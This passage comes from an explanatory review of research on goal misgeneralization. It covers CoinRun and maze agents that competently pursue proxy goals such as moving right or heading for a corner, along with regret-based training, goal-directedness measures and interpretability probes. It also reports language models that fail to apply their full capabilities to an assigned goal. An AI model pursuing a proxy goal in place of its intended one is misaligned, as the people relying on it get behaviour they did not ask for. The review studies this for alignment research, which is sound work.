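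Langosco and colleagues present a similar pair for CoinRun in the slides for their conference talk. They changed the contrast of the agent's image to show a capability failure and moved the coin to show goal misgeneralization. The slides contain no counts, so the pair only illustrates the distinction. To measure it, researchers could sort the episodes by outcome under each change. If the team's interpretation is right, changing the contrast should mainly produce more deaths and stuck characters, while moving the coin should mainly produce characters that reach the end without it.

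### Agents that fail at easier games

A shifted level may be harder than the training levels, in which case a lower score is no surprise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests agents on simplified games to avoid this problem. It introduces HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. The researchers had no access to the games' source code, so they changed values in the console's memory while the games ran. In one variation of Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped.

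In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can tell roughly how high the ball is by looking at the opponent. In the variation, the opponent stands still while the ball flies toward the agent. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle can then no longer tell how high the ball is, while one that watches the ball is unaffected. Earlier work found that agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently.

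To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people to play 15 games. Each person practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then was tested for 15 minutes on that game and 15 minutes on a variation of it. On the variations, people's scores rose sharply in 11 games, rose noticeably in 2 and fell in 2. The agents mostly did worse on the variations. Even the most robust of the standard agents, trained with IMPALA, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

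These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail at easier games, because the researchers chose 15 variations on which most agents had already done badly. The comparison with people is also uneven. Each person played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the test, which the agents could not do.

The larger problem is that a change that makes a level easier for people may not make it easier for a network. For example, a network that has only seen cars in certain colors may not recognize a car in a new color, though a person would. Its drop in score would then be a capability failure, much like the one caused by changing the contrast in CoinRun.

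The researchers also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Color changes did not affect these agents, which suggests that the image-based agents did worse after such changes because of poor recognition. But in most games where the rules or movements had changed, the performance of the agents with object lists still dropped a lot, so poor recognition can't fully explain the losses in those games.

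Even so, these losses need not come from a wrong goal. A Pong agent that watches the opponent's paddle is probably still trying to return the ball, but it uses an unreliable clue to find the ball and fails when that clue is gone. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly distinguishes shortcuts in how an agent acts from shortcuts in what it pursues, and uses the term goal misgeneralization only for the second kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* calls both misalignment.

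The paper's clearest example of a goal is Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo has to reach her child. Agents prioritize fighting enemies over the rescue. However, the game awards points for punching enemies, so the agents may be doing exactly what they were rewarded for in training. In that case, the problem is a badly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

A drop in score on an easier game is therefore less likely to mean that the new task demands more skill than the old one. The agent may still lack a skill that the old task never required. To find out, researchers would have to look at what the agent does. In Freeway with stopped cars, a chicken that stays on the curb and one that keeps walking into the same car both score zero, but for different reasons.

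### Proxies that nobody has thought of

Each of these tests began with a guess about the agent's goal. Langosco's team had to think of "move right" as a possible goal before it made sense to let the character through the wall. A test can provide evidence against the goals it compares, but other goals may predict the same result as the one that remains. The passable-wall test refutes "reach the wall" but does not show, for instance, whether the agent heads right in general or toward whatever part of the level it has not yet seen.

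Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain their agents' behavior, and consider it enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. That is enough for their purpose, because if an agent skillfully runs past coins, the coin is not its goal, whatever its actual goal is. The exact goal matters more for predicting what the agent will do in the next unfamiliar level.

Shah and colleagues suggest a more systematic approach, which is to vary in the test the features that never change in training and estimate what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, these features would include the coin's place at the far right, the wall behind it and the character's start on the left. Shah and colleagues add that it is hard to anticipate all the kinds of variation that will matter, even in a task as simple as classifying images.

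*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines a training method that does not require anyone to name the proxy. It relies on *regret*, which is the best return possible on a level minus the return the agent gets there:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $V$ is its expected return. A second program, the *adversary*, looks for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent for training. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary should find these levels and keep using them until the mouse goes for the cheese.

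The paper first proves that ordinary training can fail. Suppose all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and gets the best possible return on the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, the gap is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore stop at this agent, though the proof doesn't show that it will.

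*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret across levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and so has a worst-case regret of 0. If training comes within $\epsilon$ of 0 and the adversary always finds the worst levels, the agent's return is at most $\epsilon$ below optimal on any level. Such an agent has neither a harmful proxy goal nor a serious lack of skill, at least on the levels the adversary can reach.

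The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third, a version of keys and chests, had 3 keys and 10 chests on ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests on distinguishing ones. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

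In the corner and chest games, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced agents with the wrong goal unless at least about 10 percent of the levels separated the proxy from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The agents with the wrong goal scored high by the proxy reward on the test levels, so they were pursuing the proxy competently. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels made a large difference.

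The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with an even smaller share. The best method also made small random edits to levels where the agent had high regret, and it calculated the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

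For most games nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. This estimate can be too low when the agent persistently pursues a wrong goal. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a certain maze, its highest and current returns there are both 0. The estimated regret is then also 0, and the adversary has no incentive to choose that maze. In the chest game, where agents rarely opened many chests by chance on the distinguishing levels, the editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

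Regret is calculated from return, so it can't separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill either. This hardly matters during training, since an agent with either problem needs practice on the levels where its regret is high. To find out which problem an agent had, the researchers still had to guess the proxy goal and write a reward for it.

The method also depends on which levels the adversary can obtain. The researchers assume that training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, the editing method could still prevent the wrong goal, but only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. An adversary limited to CoinRun's original generator would find levels with difficult terrain, but none with the coin away from the right end.

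## Probabilistic tests of whether behavior is goal-directed

Researchers use distinguishing levels to test one guessed proxy at a time. Probabilistic tests instead measure how well a large set of possible goals predicts the agent's actions. If the goals predict the actions much better than a description without goals does, a low return probably doesn't come from aimless behavior.

### Agents and devices

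*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It compares describing a system as a *device*, which has a fixed reaction to each observation, with describing it as an *agent*, which chooses actions that serve a goal. This is a narrower sense of "agent" than usual.

A network can count as an agent in this sense even if it only reacts to its current input. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A full description of its reactions would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

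Let $\tau$ be a *trajectory*, the record of observations and actions in one episode. In the notation of Langosco and colleagues, who later adopted the method, its probability under each description is

$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\quad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum, the *agent mixture*, runs over possible goals, each written as a reward function $R$. It multiplies the probability of the trajectory for a system pursuing $R$ by the *prior* $\eta(R)$, the weight that $R$ gets before anyone has seen the behavior. The *device mixture* does the same for every fixed reaction $d$. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

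$$p(agt \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{agt}(\tau)}{p_{agt}(\tau) + p_{dev}(\tau)}$$

These probabilities are tiny for long trajectories, so $-\ln p$ is easier to work with. It is lower when a description predicts the trajectory better.

A real agent makes mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that it takes a best action most of the time and some other action at a certain error rate. They don't know the error rate and therefore average over all rates from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four directions to move in and one best move at every step. A trajectory of $T$ steps with $k$ errors then has the probability

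$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}\,3^k}$$

For 20 steps without an error, the negative log-probability is $\ln 21$, or about 3.0. Two errors raise it to 10.5, still far below the 27.7 for choosing every move at random. An agent can therefore make a few errors and still be recognizable as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid with four colored balloons as the only possible goals. The devices could react only to the kind of square in front of them and to their own last move. The costs for five trajectories were these:

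| Trajectory | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

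The random trajectory is classified as a device only because the agent description fits it even worse. Pure guessing would have a loss of 138.6, lower than that of either description, so neither explains the behavior.

In a sixth trajectory, the system headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Modeling the system as a device gave a score of 64.5 (lower is a better fit), compared with 92.1 for an agent with a single goal and 30.3 for an agent that may change its goal. The system therefore counts as an agent only if the researchers allow for goal changes. The same choice would matter for the agent in Keys and Chests, which may pursue keys first and chests later.

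### Four scripted trajectories

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. The definition requires that the policy get a low return and that its trajectories be, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

They checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, and Orseau ran the calculation himself. No network was involved. They fixed one start square and one goal square, then wrote rules that generate four types of trajectory, each beginning at a random square:

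- *In-distribution:* the goal is in its usual square, and the trajectory takes the shortest route there.
- *Goal misgeneralization:* the goal is somewhere else, but the trajectory still takes the shortest route to the usual square, like the mouse that went to the corner of the maze.
- *Capability failure:* the goal is in its usual square, but the trajectory moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to meet the route from the usual start to the goal, it follows that route, as a policy that had memorized it would.
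- *Robust:* the goal is in a random square, and the trajectory takes the shortest route there.

The agent mixture contained one goal for every accessible square, plus the goal of going wherever the target currently is, all with equal priors. For each goal they assumed near-optimal behavior with random errors and averaged over the error rate, as in the original method. The devices could see whether the square in front of them was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The results were these:

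| Trajectory | Cost as an agent | Cost as a device | Published probability of being an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The probability depends only on the difference between the two costs. For goal misgeneralization it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,14.1 - 30}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-15.9}} \approx 0.9999999$$

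which means odds of about 8 million to 1 in favor of an agent. The published 0.9999 looks like the same number cut off after four digits. For the capability failure, the published costs give

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,72 - 69}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3}} \approx 0.047$$

rather than 0.0674. Rounding is enough to explain the discrepancy. A cost printed as 72 can be anything from 71.5 to 72.5, and one printed as 69 anything from 68.5 to 69.5. The true difference can therefore lie between 2 and 4, and the probability between 0.119 and 0.018. A difference of about 2.63 would produce the published value.

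The odds against an agent in this case are only about 14 to 1. Guessing fifty random moves in four directions gives a log loss of $50 \ln 4$, or 69.3, so the device mixture predicted the capability failure about as well as guessing. The test favors the device description because the agent description predicts the moves slightly worse, as with the random trajectory in the original paper.

The calculation separates the scripted wrong goal from the scripted lack of skill, which the return could not do. It doesn't separate the wrong goal from the right one, since both score 0.9999, and the definition relies on the low return for that. The definition can therefore misclassify a clumsy coin-seeker such as agent A. To handle such cases, researchers could use the same calculation to find out which goals best explain the behavior:

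$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

If the coin came out as the most probable goal, the low return would be evidence of a lack of skill. However, a single trajectory may not be enough to identify the goal, because every move on a shortest route to the corner is also a best move toward any square farther along the same route. Narrowing the goal down requires trajectories that approach the corner from several sides.

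### How much depends on the devices

Because Langosco and colleagues scripted the trajectories, the experiment shows only that the formula can classify clear examples of its own categories. Shortest routes fit the model of an agent almost perfectly, and random moves fit no model. A trained network may fail in less clear-cut ways. For example, a character that keeps pushing against the same crate behaves so repetitively that a very simple device can predict it.

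The result also depends on how much the devices can observe. In the grid they couldn't observe their own position, so no device could learn a route. If they could, then under Orseau and colleagues' way of averaging over reactions, the first move from each new square would have a log loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, and the loss would be smaller on later visits if the system made the same move again. Over one route of 20 new squares, a goal would still predict the moves with a lower total loss. Over hundreds of routes through the same squares to the same corner, the device would come to predict most moves nearly as well as the goal does.

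Whether a CoinRun agent counts as goal-directed could depend on which devices the test includes. "Press right, and jump when something is in the way" is a fixed reaction, and a set of devices that includes it might predict the actions of an agent that runs past coins better than any goal does. The formal definition would then not count this agent as a case of goal misgeneralization, even though it crosses the level skillfully and ignores the coin. This can happen, since the system that turns at walls gets around its grid without trouble and is still classified as a device.

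Langosco and colleagues did not apply the calculation to their CoinRun network. They acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is hard and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The grid has at most 400 squares, and a computer can work out the best move from each square for each goal. A CoinRun level has far more possible states, and nobody has a list of all the goals a network might have learned there. They also mention finding $p(\tau \mid R)$ by training an agent on each goal and observing its behavior, but that would require a full training run for every goal.

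### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but its baseline is random guessing instead of devices. Its measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much a goal improves predictions of the agent's actions over that baseline.

They express a goal as a *utility function* $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success that an agent could have with $U$, they take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assumptions about the agent beyond how well it does. In games like the ones here, these policies have the form

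$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is, roughly, the utility to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The number $\beta$ expresses competence. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches the best one. MEG uses the value of $\beta$ that predicts the observed policy $\pi$ best:

$$MEG_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

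Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $E_\pi$ is the average over what the agent actually does.

Suppose a mouse makes one choice, left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 80 percent. The model's average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, because $\beta$ can be negative. MEG is therefore high whether the mouse consistently seeks or consistently avoids the cheese, and one has to check the sign of $\beta$ or the return to tell which.

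When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. They represent the utility function with a small neural network that assigns a value to each state, and adjust this network and $\beta$ together. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it upward. The goal pays 10, the cliff costs 10 and every other square costs 1. In one experiment they widened the goal from one square to four, and in another they made an optimal policy act at random part of the time. Some of the scores were these:

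| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal, goal one square wide | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal four squares wide | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random action 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random action 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |

In the first row, the utility function that the search found scores lower than the actual reward, which shows that the search misses some good candidates.

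A low score for the intended reward and a high score for some other utility function are not enough to diagnose a wrong goal, because this pattern appears twice in the table for policies that have the right goal. The optimal policy with the wide goal always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the intended reward does. MacDermott and colleagues explain that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit.

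The policy in the third row pursues the actual reward but errs a tenth of the time. It probably scores low because MEG's models make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward, whereas this policy errs just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A CoinRun agent that pursues the coin but sometimes runs into saws might get a low score for the same reason. MEG would then fail to distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal.

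MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, MEG is at least as high for that variable as for the outcome, provided the search covers all utility functions over each. A high score for the intermediate variable therefore doesn't show that the agent values it for its own sake rather than as a means to the outcome.

MEG also takes a lot of computation to measure. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the environment, and they must recompute $Q$ each time they adjust $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues expect this may be intractable in large environments, and they ran only small experiments. Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would still need levels that separate the coin from the right-hand end, because on ordinary CoinRun levels the two goals would get nearly the same MEG score.

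In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to the whole approach. They argue that these measures capture only how well a formal model fits a system, and that no amount of behavior can determine how specifically to describe a goal, such as whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

Orseau and colleagues would accept part of this objection, since they call their own definition relative to an observer. The objection is less damaging for CoinRun than it sounds. The passable wall made it possible to tell "reach the wall" from "move right", and if no possible level can distinguish two descriptions, choosing between them doesn't change any predictions. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure should distinguish being directed at a goal from being able to reach it.

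### Adjusting for skill in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to make this distinction by measuring skill separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities for a given goal, and compute it as

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{random return}}{\text{return predicted from skills} - \text{random return}}$$

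A value of 1 means the model does as well as its skills allow, even if that isn't very well. A value of 0 means it does no better than random actions.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has an error of around 10 percent. Researchers test how well the model can measure with a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated builder's towers 17 and the model's towers 16. The model's goal-directedness is then 0.5.

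In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others that involved planning and building towers of equal height. Most models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

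The ratio differs from raw performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower it had been told to build, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, so its ratio was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not solve the task that included planning perfectly either, but they did about as well as expected from their separate skills. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the ratio measures something fairly stable. These models are now old, so their scores have little bearing on current models.

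In principle the ratio could separate agents A and B, the invented CoinRun agents that both get 59 percent of moved coins. Suppose random button presses get 30 percent, and separate tests of running and jumping predict 60 percent for A and 95 percent for B. A's ratio is then 29/30, or 0.97, and B's is 29/65, or 0.45. A is doing about as well as its skills allow, while B has skills it isn't using to get coins.

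Those skills are hard to measure in a CoinRun network because, unlike a language model, it can't be told to do a subtask. To find out whether it can jump onto a platform with a coin, researchers would have to give it the brief further training that Shah and colleagues propose.

A low ratio also doesn't identify a proxy goal. B would score 0.45 whether it was running to the end, chasing monsters or standing still in half the levels. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They mention that training may have given the models other goals, such as giving short answers, which could compete with careful measuring, but they don't test for these. Their method also assumes that a model applies itself fully to the small subtasks and understands how to combine them. If it doesn't understand how, the method mistakes a planning failure for a lack of motivation.

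### Work from 2026

Some newer work grades goal-directedness instead of calculating it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on American case law and philosophy. Its scoring includes whether a system keeps a stable goal when someone tries to redirect it. The lowest level is purely reactive behavior, much like that of a device.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the moves of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with optimal ones. The model received each grid as text and had to reach a goal square. It made more errors in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. The errors therefore seem to come from difficulty rather than from a directional preference like the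 CoinRun agent's preference for moving right.

They also tested for a proxy by adding a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of attempts, so the success rate alone would not have shown that it was drawn to the key. It picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wasted moves went toward the key.

In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of attempts. A model unaffected by the key might pick it up about half the time, but the true base rate depends on how often the model takes that route when no key is there, which the main results do not include. The success rate was 71.4 percent with the key and 75.5 percent without it. With about 100 attempts each, that difference could easily be chance.

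Arghal and colleagues support looking beyond behavior by citing a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that inferences about goals are limited when a system's internal model of the world differs from the real one. For example, a mouse whose goal is the empty corner takes the same route through the maze as a mouse whose goal is cheese but which wrongly represents the cheese as being in that corner.

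## Evidence from inside the network

Different goals can produce the same behavior, so some researchers have examined the networks themselves. They look for what a network detects and test whether changing this also changes what the agent does.

### What a CoinRun network detects

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, analysed the inside of a CoinRun network before anyone had tested one with the coin moved. They trained a small network with five convolutional layers for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed about 1 level in 200. A convolutional layer turns the image into a stack of grids called *channels*. Each number in a channel, called an *activation*, measures how strongly a pattern is present at one place in the image.

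To find out which activations matter, they used *attribution*, which divides the critic's prediction into contributions. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of one layer for the image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which computes the prediction from them. The contributions are

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha \;\odot\; A(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In effect, the formula turns the layer up gradually from zero and records how much each activation raises or lowers the prediction along the way. The contributions add up to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$.

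The team then combined the channels into a few *features* and labeled each one by looking at the image patches that activated it most. In the third layer, they found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, the ends of platforms and long walls like the one at the end of a level.

They used these features to trace several hand-picked failures step by step. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view, and the character drifted too far in mid-air to avoid the saw when it reappeared. In another, the platform the character was going to land on moved below the edge of the screen. The network has no memory, so it can't react to something that is no longer visible. Both episodes have a return of 0 because the agent lacked skill.

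Hilton and colleagues checked their labels by editing the network. They removed the buzzsaw feature from the input to the next layer and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Buzzsaws caused the agent to fail in 12.76 percent of levels, up from 0.37 percent, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible and left the network unedited, buzzsaws caused failures in 32.20 percent of levels. Removing the feature therefore had about 39 percent of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, which means the network also detects them in some other way.

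They did not make the same edit for coins. Trying that edit on levels with moved coins would be a good test of the agent's goal, because an agent that goes for coins should get fewer of them after the edit, while one that just runs right should get about as many as before.

The features were only interpretable if the network had trained on many levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features in each of two networks per training set, with these average results:

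| Training levels | Held-out levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgments were subjective. For one of the networks with 100 training levels, one researcher called 52.5 percent of the features interpretable, while the second researcher put the share at 8.75 percent. Still, the trend is large and fits the team's guess that networks form clear features for whatever varies in training. With 100 training levels, the critic's prediction rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and the features picked out irrelevant background objects.

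CoinRun's generator always pairs the coin with the end wall, which limits what attribution can reveal about the agent's goal. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example. Suppose the network's prediction should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions make the same predictions on ordinary levels but different ones for a coin without a wall. Finding that a coin raises the prediction on ordinary levels is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will respond to a moved coin. When Langosco's team tested this same network with moved coins, the agent ran past them.

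The coin also never appeared in the left half of the image during training, because the character is always in the center and the coin was always to its right. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so it could probably detect a coin on the left. But the later layers were never trained to use that information, which may be why the agent that Armstrong and colleagues watched kept jumping against the right-hand wall when the coin was visible to its left.

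### The critic's predictions with and without a coin

In 2021, Koch and colleagues applied Hilton's tools to levels with moved coins. The coin had contributed positively to the prediction on ordinary levels, but it generally did not on these. They also no longer found a single clean coin feature, only several that mixed coins with buzzsaws or colored ground.

One reader pointed out that more had changed in the shifted levels than the coin's position, because they came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the velocity squares the network had trained with. The reader also gave two possible reasons for a smaller contribution. The early layers might respond less to a moved coin, which would mean the network was failing to recognize coins. Or the later layers might make less use of that response, which would mean the network recognized coins but didn't expect a reward from them. The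 analysis did not distinguish between these explanations.

Langosco and colleagues then ran a simpler test on their own network. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and compared the critic's average predictions. The average prediction was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

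The images from the end of the level are the most informative. Without a coin there, the correct prediction is zero, yet the critic predicted about as much as it did with one. The critic's lack of reaction to a coin halfway through the level is harder to interpret, because it is supposed to predict what this agent will collect, and this agent runs past many coins. But the agent also bumps into many, so a good critic should have predicted at least somewhat more when a coin was in sight.

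The team also made attribution maps, using a cruder method than Hilton's, to see which parts of the image raise the prediction. For each pixel, they calculated how much the prediction would change if the pixel changed slightly. They averaged this over the three color channels, scaled it by the largest value in the map and blurred the result. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

They concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. They were cautious partly because the signs of the effects often made no sense, with buzzsaws sometimes appearing to raise the prediction, so they relied on the size of the effects alone. A map of this kind also describes the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, while removing a coin changes many pixels at once by a large amount. The comparison of the 950 images doesn't have this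 weakness.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) argues that, in general, such maps can suggest explanations of an agent's behavior but not establish them. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have continued to use them mainly for exploration. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses related maps to compare what five kinds of agents attend to in CoinRun, but the agents were trained on only 10 levels. Hilton and colleagues' results suggest that agents trained on so few levels are unlikely to have interpretable features.

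### Actor and critic at the passable wall

The critic's predictions suggest that the agent is trying to reach the end wall, but the actor keeps moving the character right when the wall is passable. In a typical episode from that test, the prediction peaked around step 35, when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

PPO uses the critic to train the actor, but the two can still conflict like this because no training level required the character to stop at the wall. They share convolutional layers but have separate layers after them, so they can use the same detected objects differently.

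Langosco and colleagues describe this as two different proxy goals, one for the critic and one for the actor. "Goal" may be the wrong word for the critic, since it does not choose actions, and a high prediction at an empty wall is just a wrong prediction. Either way, it is hard to say what "the goal of the agent" would refer to inside this network.

### The mouse that often goes for the cheese

Langosco's team trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese in a top right region of a different size. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, mainly studied the network trained with a 5-by-5 region. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside this region and the route to it branched off the route to the top right corner. They call the square where the two routes split the *decision square*.

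The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. The cheese was never on the mouse's route to the corner, so it can't have picked up most of it by accident on the way. This mouse therefore doesn't ignore cheese, although it misses it often enough to lose a good deal of return.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict its choice with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They used three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. A longer distance made the mouse less likely to get the cheese in all three cases. These are the shares of mazes in which the prediction was right:

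| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Always predicting "cheese" | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, and that seeing cheese nearby draws the mouse toward it even if the path is long. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated, and dropping either one lowers prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the 13 networks they compared, the straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

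The cheese's distance from the corner matters most, which fits a mouse that heads for the top right and turns aside for cheese if the detour is short enough. One could describe this as two goals or as a single trade-off. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses the trade-off description for other maze agents, which had learned to reach objects of a certain color and shape. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and gave every object a score, so that a larger difference in scores meant a stronger preference. In about 90 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agent's preferences were therefore fairly consistent, but they weren't limited to a single goal, since many of the objects had never earned it any reward.

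Mini's result doesn't contradict the original experiment, in which the cheese was always exactly in the corner. The networks trained with a cheese region of size 1 or 2 did not go for cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 area. "Ignores the cheese" fairly describes those networks, but is wrong for the network trained with a slightly larger region.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid, and found 11 that were active wherever the cheese was. The network can detect cheese in places where there was none in training, so when the mouse goes to the corner instead, poor recognition is unlikely to be the main reason. Whether poor recognition explained the agent's behavior in CoinRun remained an open question.

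A channel can respond to cheese without affecting the mouse's choices. To test for an effect, the team replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

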